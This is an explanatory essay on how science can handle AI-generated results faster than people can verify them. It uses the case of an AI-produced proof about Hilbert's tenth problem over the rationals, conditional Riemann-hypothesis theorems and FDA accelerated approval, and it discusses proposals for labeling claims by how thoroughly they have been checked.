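The speed at which researchers build on a result matters because errors take time to find. Suppose it takes a year to check a result. If researchers wait two years before building on it, they will usually hear about a mistake first. If AI lets them add a new result every month, each based on the last, 12 later results could depend on a mistake by the time anyone finds it.

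*Verification debt* is the checking that remains to be done on results others already rely on. Celik and Al-Hashimi advise researchers to stop and check whenever several conclusions depend on one unexamined assumption, because an error in that assumption would spread furthest.

### What happened to Hilbert's tenth problem

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists. Mathematicians still didn't know whether a method existed for solutions in fractions. The two questions differ because an equation such as 4x² = 1 has a solution in fractions (x = ½) but none in whole numbers.

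OpenAI's October release included a 62-page proof that no algorithm exists for fractions either. It had no Lean version, and it relied on two other results from the same release that nobody outside the company had confirmed. The proof used one of them, a "2-converse" theorem about elliptic curves (curves with equations such as y² = x³ − 2), to show that certain points with fractional coordinates exist. It used the other, Fontaine–Mazur modularity at the prime 2, to help limit how large the numerators and denominators of certain fractions can be.

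Xie's list of dependencies shows that the modularity manuscript relied in turn on an August 2026 preprint by Thorne. Anyone relying on OpenAI's proof in early October therefore had to trust four recent manuscripts. If each was 95% likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance that all four were right was about 81%.

According to *Why should ℤ be Diophantine in ℚ?* (Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux, 2026), two AI-generated papers went further on 5 November, each proposing polynomial equations that pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions. Such equations would let mathematicians turn every question about whole-number solutions into one about fractions. An algorithm for fractions would then solve Hilbert's original problem, which Matiyasevich showed no algorithm can do. Farhangi's paper assumed that three of OpenAI's papers were correct, while Glazer's was self-contained.

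Later that month, Bhargava and Burungale (2026), in *A Diophantine definition of ℤ in ℚ*, proved this stronger result without using either unconfirmed theorem. They borrowed ideas from OpenAI's proof but found the points they needed with a criterion from 2017 and limited the fractions with a theorem from 2023.

Pasten and Vidaux (2026) wrote in *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields* on 19 November that one can safely assume that an earlier version of this proof, under Burungale's name alone, is complete. To their knowledge, OpenAI's proof was "yet to be verified".

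Mathematicians have confirmed part of one of the two cited results. Burungale and Tian (2026), in *A rank-zero 2-converse*, gave a new proof of the 2-converse for some curves of rank zero, which have only finitely many points with fractional coordinates. OpenAI's Hilbert proof needs curves with infinitely many such points, and Burungale and Tian leave the other cases for later. None of these papers confirms the modularity result.

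Someone who used only OpenAI's conclusion in October was therefore right, even though the support for it was incomplete, but anyone who used the 2-converse may still have checking to do. *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields* (2026) extends the conclusion to number systems that include √2, √3 or √6 and uses the 2-converse in one step. Xie has also used a lemma from another manuscript in the release to derive a new lower bound on the size of certain logic circuits.

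These papers support the first premise, though researchers sometimes build on work that has been checked. For example, four other papers in the October release cite the 7/8 theorem about the zeta function. According to Leech and colleagues, that theorem has a Lean proof with a nine-line statement, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check.

Mathematicians confirmed the answer to Hilbert's problem mostly by reaching it another way. Burungale and Tian found OpenAI's manuscripts hard to read, and other researchers in the field had told them the same. But the Hilbert paper named the results it depended on. The mathematician Alex Smith pointed out to Burungale that it used the 2-converse, which led Burungale to start the work that avoids it. Kozachinskiy and colleagues instead derived the stronger result from three well-known conjectures, so anyone who believes those conjectures has another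 reason to believe the conclusion.

All this took about six weeks, partly because the problem was famous enough for leading number theorists, including the Fields medallist Manjul Bhargava, to work on it. Most of the other 371 results are unlikely to receive that much attention.

### Can readers tell which results are sound?

Suppose a field has 1,000 checked results, 99% of them right, and AI systems add 4,000 unchecked ones, 60% of them right. A reader who can't tell the two groups apart should be about 68% confident in any of the 5,000. The checked results are as reliable as before, but they have lost much of their value to her. If she knew which results had been checked, she could still be 99% confident in those. The fourth premise of the argument therefore depends on the third.

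Readers can no longer treat the work behind a plausible paper as a sign of quality, so they need to know whether and how its results have been checked.

Research papers don't always make clear which results they depend on. *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields* begins by stating that OpenAI proved the theorem for fractions. *ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 26 unknowns* (2026) also credits OpenAI with a proof, but then describes later work that uses published results instead. A reader of only the opening lines couldn't tell which paper relies on the 2-converse. A list of references doesn't settle it either. *38 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals* (2026) cites both the Hilbert paper and the 2-converse, and a reader has to follow the argument to find out whether it needs them.

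Other authors are more careful. Pasten and Vidaux say in their introduction that they consider Burungale's proof complete and that several researchers are still checking Glazer's. Bhargava and Burungale write that they have not examined the details of Glazer's proof. A sentence like that takes a minute to add and saves later readers from guessing what has been checked.

Several proposals would make this routine. *Managing Trust in Post-AGI Science* would give each claim a status based on how deeply people have checked it. Ma proposes "blueprints", maps that link each claim in a project to the evidence and assumptions behind it. Celik and Al-Hashimi want similar maps to show which later claims depend on unchecked ones. On such a map, the paper on quadratic fields would link to the 2-converse. If someone refuted the 2-converse, anyone could see at once which other results needed attention.

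Labels would work best in mathematics, where it is clear whether a proof needs an earlier theorem. A biologist may choose an experiment because of ten earlier papers, none of which she strictly needs. Someone would also have to keep the labels accurate.

Still, the argument from pollution is much weaker if results are labeled to show whether and how they have been checked. Unchecked results then give scientists more ideas to pursue without lowering confidence in what they have already established. Without such labels, the argument is hard to reject, and AI makes it more pressing by adding claims faster than people can sort them.

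### Prediction and technology as tests

People also test results by using them. According to relativity, the clocks on GPS satellites should run ahead of clocks on the ground by about 38 microseconds a day, so engineers correct for the difference. Without the correction, position errors would grow by roughly ten kilometres a day. A driver whose map works therefore has some evidence for relativity, even if she has never heard of the theory.

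A successful prediction is stronger evidence for a claim when the outcome would have been unlikely if the claim were false. If a claim predicts an outcome that would have happened half the time anyway, success doubles the odds that the claim is true. If the outcome would have happened only once in 1,000 times, success multiplies the odds by 1,000. Scientists can therefore test an AI system's theory without following its reasoning, by asking the system for a prediction that everyone else expects to fail and then doing the experiment.

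Practical success supports only the part of a theory that people use. Acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers for years while most doctors were wrong about what caused them. Some errors would also take too long to show up, as with a pill whose benefit is expected only after ten years.

Many results in pure mathematics have no use that would expose a mistake. If the theorem about equations in fractions were false, an algorithm that nobody has written would exist, but no machine would break down. Mathematicians can trust such a theorem only if it comes from a reliable source, someone has checked the proof, or there is another proof.

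### Public confidence is a separate question

Surveys of confidence can't show whether that confidence is warranted, because a person can trust an unreliable source or distrust a reliable one.

In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of US adults with at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023. A year later it was 76%. The reliability of scientific results is very unlikely to have followed the same path. Politics and the pandemic probably explain more of the change.

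Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), the largest recent international study. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the study found no general collapse. It also measured separately some of the qualities that Hardwig considered necessary. While 78% of people thought scientists were qualified to do important research, only 57% thought most of them were honest.

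Attitudes to AI also depend on the question asked. In a 2025 Pew survey, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, but about two thirds thought AI should play at least a small part in developing new medicines. These answers don't show whether people would trust a particular AI-made result, or whether that trust would be warranted.

Confidence in AI can even make people less likely to check its answers. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence reported putting less effort into critical thinking. The survey can't show whether one caused the other, but a scientist with good reason to trust a system could still become careless about the answers it is likely to get wrong.

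In *No Replication, No Trust?* (2020), Tobias Wingen and colleagues found that people trusted psychology less after learning how many of its findings had failed to replicate. This was a reasonable response. But the researchers detected no recovery in trust when they told people that psychologists had since made their findings more replicable, though the study may have been too small to detect a modest one.

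If the public reacts to AI-made results in the same way, a few prominent failures could reduce confidence in well-checked results too, and better checking might not restore it soon. Journals therefore can't use surveys of public confidence to judge whether their checks are good enough. They could learn more by asking outside experts to recheck a random sample of their published papers.

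## Using results before they are verified

People can also use a result without trusting it. Number theorists have relied on the Riemann hypothesis for decades without a proof, and even those who doubted it could use it, because they stated it as an assumption in their theorems. This is the best argument that scientific institutions can absorb results faster than people verify them, provided the institutions keep track of what people have checked.

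### Accepting a result without believing it

Philosophers call this acceptance. In a 1992 book, Cohen distinguished it from belief. Someone who believes a claim is disposed to feel that it is true, while someone who accepts it adopts a policy of treating it as given when deciding what to do or think in a particular setting. People can choose what to accept but can't simply choose what to believe. Belief also comes in degrees, whereas people either accept a claim or don't.

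A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she argues his case, but not while she decides whether to take it. In *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, Dellsén uses this example to show that acceptance can change with the setting while belief stays the same. He also mentions a well-known paper in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers both defended a thesis that one of them evidently believed less, since they listed themselves "in the order of degree of belief in the central thesis".

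Bas van Fraassen had used the word for something more demanding in *The Scientific Image* (1980). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008), a scientist who accepts a theory in his sense commits herself to working within it. She also believes all its claims about what people can observe without instruments, but she needn't believe its claims about atoms.

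Cohen's version is more useful for an untested heart pill, because a hospital could adopt a policy of prescribing the pill even if its doctors thought it had only a 60% chance of working. Van Fraassen's version doesn't help, because people can observe heart attacks, so accepting that the pill works would mean believing what the trial has yet to show.

The drawback of accepting results is that it hides how doubtful they are. Suppose a researcher believes any claim she considers more than 90% likely, and gives each of two unrelated claims a 94% chance. She believes each claim, but she doesn't believe that both are true, because the chance of that is only about 88%. But Dellsén argues that if she accepts both as premises for an explanation, she should also accept whatever follows from them, including that both are true. An institution that works from accepted results therefore has to record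 its doubts separately.

### Should scientists believe what they publish?

*Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* (Dang and Bright, 2021) argues that scientists may properly publish conclusions they don't believe. Its main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays consist mainly of particles, each made of a positive and a negative charge bound together. Most physicists thought the rays were pulses in the ether, a view that Charles Barkla's experiments supported.

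Bragg wrote in *Nature* of "experimental proof" that gamma rays are material. But in a private letter of 1910, he called his theory only "the best model to be devised at present". Two years later, physicists ruled his theory out by showing that crystals diffract X-rays as they would diffract waves.

The dispute was still productive. Bragg had used high-energy X-rays, which behaved more like particles, while Barkla had used low-energy ones, which behaved more like waves. Physicists compared the conflicting results and learned that the way X-rays are produced affects their energy. Both men later won Nobel Prizes for work on X-rays.

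Dang and Bright draw two general arguments from such cases. First, fields progress by having people pursue rival ideas, most of which must be wrong, so a rule against publishing false conclusions would prevent necessary work. Second, scientists know that many new findings on hard problems turn out to be false. A scientist who accounts for this may be unable to believe her own conclusion, and a rule requiring scientists to believe what they publish would favour colleagues who were ignorant of this record or thought themselves exempt from it.

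They propose instead that an author should publish a conclusion only if her own properly conducted study and the earlier work her field expects her to consult would justify her in believing it. She can meet this standard even if the rest of the evidence is against her.

Dang and Bright limit their argument to claims that scientists address to one another. Dethier (2022), in *Science, assertion, and the common ground*, objects that other people read those claims too. He imagines a climate scientist, Edward, whose new method suggests that humans have contributed less to global warming than previously thought. Edward knows from thirty years of earlier research that his method is probably faulty. He also knows that media outlets that deny climate change will seize on the paper, but he publishes it without a warning. His colleagues treat the result as a reason to examine the method, while the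 outlets use it to argue against climate action.

Edward could have prevented much of the misunderstanding with a sentence about the earlier research. Buckwalter argues in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing* that expecting authors to believe their main claims encourages this kind of care, because an author with doubts has to weaken the claim until she can believe it. He notes that Bragg hedged some of his published claims and admitted privately that he had "no right to claim more".

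Dethier's objection therefore supports clear labels more than a ban on publishing claims one does not believe. Volume is a greater difficulty for Dang and Bright. Bragg's mistake was useful because Barkla and others had time to answer it. If AI systems proposed a thousand such theories a month, most would get no answer. Their argument also covers only publication, and a doctor needs stronger grounds to treat a patient than a physicist needs to propose a theory.

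### Theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis

*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". When the hypothesis was proved in November 2026, they could drop the "if" without rewriting those proofs, because anyone who has proved that A implies B can conclude B once they learn that A is true.

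One example is a limit on how large the first prime in an evenly spaced sequence can be. Among the numbers ending in 001, the first prime is 3,001, because 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13 and 2,001 is 3 × 667. In general, the sequence starts with a positive number smaller than *q* that shares no factor with *q* other than 1, and it goes up in steps of *q*. Mathematicians had proved that the first prime is at most a constant times *q*⁵. If they assumed the unproven generalized Riemann hypothesis, they could replace the 5 with any number above 2. Doubling *q* multiplies the first limit by 32, but the second by only a little more than 4. *Consequences of "No Siegel zeros"* (2026) gives both exponents and states which one needs the assumption.

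The computer check of Alpöge's proof confirmed the hypothesis, but it did not cover the hundreds of arguments that assume it. If an old paper contains a mistake in deriving its conclusion from the hypothesis, the mistake is still there.

Some theorems that assume a Riemann hypothesis remain conditional despite Alpöge's proof. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) states that its result covers the Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes the zeta function. Other functions have Riemann hypotheses of their own, and Alpöge expected to need more time to extend his method to them. *On smooth projective hypersurfaces over Z* (2026) reports that one of its bounds would rise from 661.168 to 666.0799 if the Riemann hypothesis held for a function outside this family. The paper names the function, so readers can tell that the proof doesn't cover it, whereas the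 label "assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis" alone could have misled them.

Mathematicians could use the generalized Riemann hypothesis without believing it. Carl Friedrich Gauss conjectured that a quantity called the class number grows without limit in a certain family of number systems. Erich Hecke showed that this follows if the hypothesis is true. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn, building on work by Max Deuring, showed that it also follows if the hypothesis is false. Mathematicians thus proved the conjecture by accepting in turn two assumptions that no one could consistently believe together.

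If someone disproved the Riemann hypothesis, the theorems that assume it would still be valid, but most would be useless. Readers could identify these theorems from their opening words, which state the assumption.

### Drugs sold before the final trial

Under a scheme called accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious disease before trials have confirmed that it helps patients. The drug must improve an early measurement, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. If they don't, the FDA can withdraw its approval.

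Lives can be lost whether or not patients wait for a new drug to be verified. Suppose 10,000 patients a year would take the drug, and further trials would take four years. If the drug works, it saves five in every 100 patients who take it. If it doesn't, its side effects kill one in 100.

| | If the drug works | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Wait four years for the trials | 2,000 patients die who could have lived | No harm |
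| Sell it now, and finish the trials in four years | No avoidable deaths | 400 patients die of side effects |
| Sell it now, and finish the trials in eight years | No avoidable deaths | 800 patients die of side effects |

If the trials finish on time, selling such drugs early saves lives on average if more than one in six work. If the trials take eight years, more than two in seven must work for early sale to be better than a four-year wait. The severity of the disease matters even more. If a working drug saved only one patient in 1,000 and the side effects were just as dangerous, more than ten in eleven would have to work, even with trials that finished on time.

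Selling a drug early can delay its trials. The company is already earning money from the drug, and a disappointing trial could end those sales. Patients who can get the drug from their own doctor also have less reason to join a trial that might give them something else. Mathematicians who assumed the Riemann hypothesis had no similar reason to delay a proof, because it could only make their theorems more valuable.

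A regulator therefore needs to know how many of its early approvals are confirmed by later trials, how many it withdraws, and how many trials are overdue. The share confirmed isn't enough by itself, because a company can leave the trials of its least promising drugs unfinished.

### What early use requires

Five safeguards matter in both fields, though not equally.

| | Theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis | Drugs with accelerated approval |
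|---|---|---|
| A visible label | The theorem states the assumption | The prescribing information can say that the benefit is unconfirmed, but a patient may never read it |
| A list of what depends on the result | No complete list, but each theorem identifies itself | Prescription records can identify the patients |
| A deadline for checking | None, and the proof came 167 years after the hypothesis | The regulator can set dates for the trials |
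| A way to withdraw | Mathematicians stop using the theorem | The regulator withdraws approval and doctors stop prescribing |
| A limit on harm | An error mostly wastes mathematicians' time | Only drugs for serious diseases qualify |

Mathematicians managed without a deadline because waiting did little harm and the label stayed with the theorem. A label is less useful in medicine, where it helps a doctor and patient decide whether to take the risk but doesn't change the side effects. The deadline and the power to withdraw matter more, because each limits how many people take a useless drug. In the example above, another 200 patients would die if doctors kept prescribing the drug for two years after the trials failed.

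### Giving each claim a status

*Managing Trust in Post-AGI Science* would extend the mathematicians' label to the rest of science by giving claims graded statuses and setting conditions for moving between them. If claims could move down as well as up, the scheme would also provide a way to withdraw them. It would still need deadlines, because otherwise a claim could remain provisional for twenty years while so many people built on it that they forgot it was unconfirmed.

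The same proposal would use prediction markets, along with statistical thresholds and searches for anomalies, to choose which claims to check first. Forecasters in the SCORE project predicted roughly three quarters of replication results correctly, but other teams went on to repeat the studies they were judging. A market for thousands of unchecked claims would have trouble settling bets on those that nobody had repeated.

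Suppose a field has 1,000 claims and can check 40. If it picks the 40 at random and refunds bets on the rest, a trader who expects to gain $10 on each settled bet can expect only 40 cents on each bet she places, which hardly pays her to read a paper. If the field instead checked only the claims that traders doubt, it would never discover which of the claims they believe are false.

The market price also doesn't measure how much damage an error would do. A claim with a 95% chance of being true may deserve a check before one with a 50% chance if a hundred later results rely on the first and none on the second. Anyone using the market to decide what to check first would therefore also need a list of the results that rely on each claim.

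### Attaching the evidence to the claim

Ma's blueprints, which map claims and their evidence, could supply part of that list. A reviewer can attach an objection to the exact claim it concerns, and software warns the author if a claim marked as supported has no support. Ma has built a prototype but says the main benefit, less work for the people who check, has not been fully tested.

Mathematicians already use a similar tool, leanblueprint, to divide long proofs into small pieces. It helped many people, including non-experts, work together on a formal proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Lean checks whether each piece is correct, but in other fields, an author could link a claim to evidence that doesn't support it, and the software couldn't detect this.

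Earlier attempts to publish claims in a structured form mostly stalled because authors did the extra work and got little in return. Ma expects AI agents to do much of that work now. That removes one obstacle, but an AI system can fill in a convincing blueprint for a bad paper.

Monperrus, in *Designing a Scientific System Ready for AI Generated Papers*, suggests that papers include material a computer can test, such as runnable code, protein structure files and machine-readable laboratory instructions. He also suggests that each paper state which AI system produced it and which people, if any, validated it. Automated tests would work well for a claim about an algorithm, but they couldn't confirm that anyone had carried out a laboratory experiment.

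### Two tiers of review

Jay Maddock and Meg Patterson, public health researchers, propose that AI review the simpler studies and humans review the rest. According to Texas A&M's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026), AI would review studies such as surveys taken at a single point in time and systematic reviews, which summarise the existing studies on a question. Journals would label these papers as AI-reviewed, have people recheck a random sample and use any corrections to improve the system. Human reviewers would handle experiments and studies that follow people over time.

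The scheme is still a proposal, and Maddock says it first needs "buy-in". The AAAI conference has tried AI reviews on a large scale, but it added them to human reviews without replacing any.

The label and the random checks are good features, but the choice of papers for the AI tier is questionable. Maddock and Patterson would remove human reviewers from health research papers that summarise earlier work. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began requiring survey articles, a similar kind of paper, to have passed peer review, because AI had made papers without new results so easy to write.

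Random checks would show how common errors were, but not where most of them were. If a journal published 500 AI-reviewed papers, rechecked 50 and found serious errors in five, it could expect about 45 more among the other 450. Readers might tolerate that in surveys of students' sleeping habits, but doctors use systematic reviews to decide which drugs to prescribe, so one error could affect thousands of patients. Journals would do better to assign human reviewers to the papers in which a mistake could cause the most harm, even when the study is simple.
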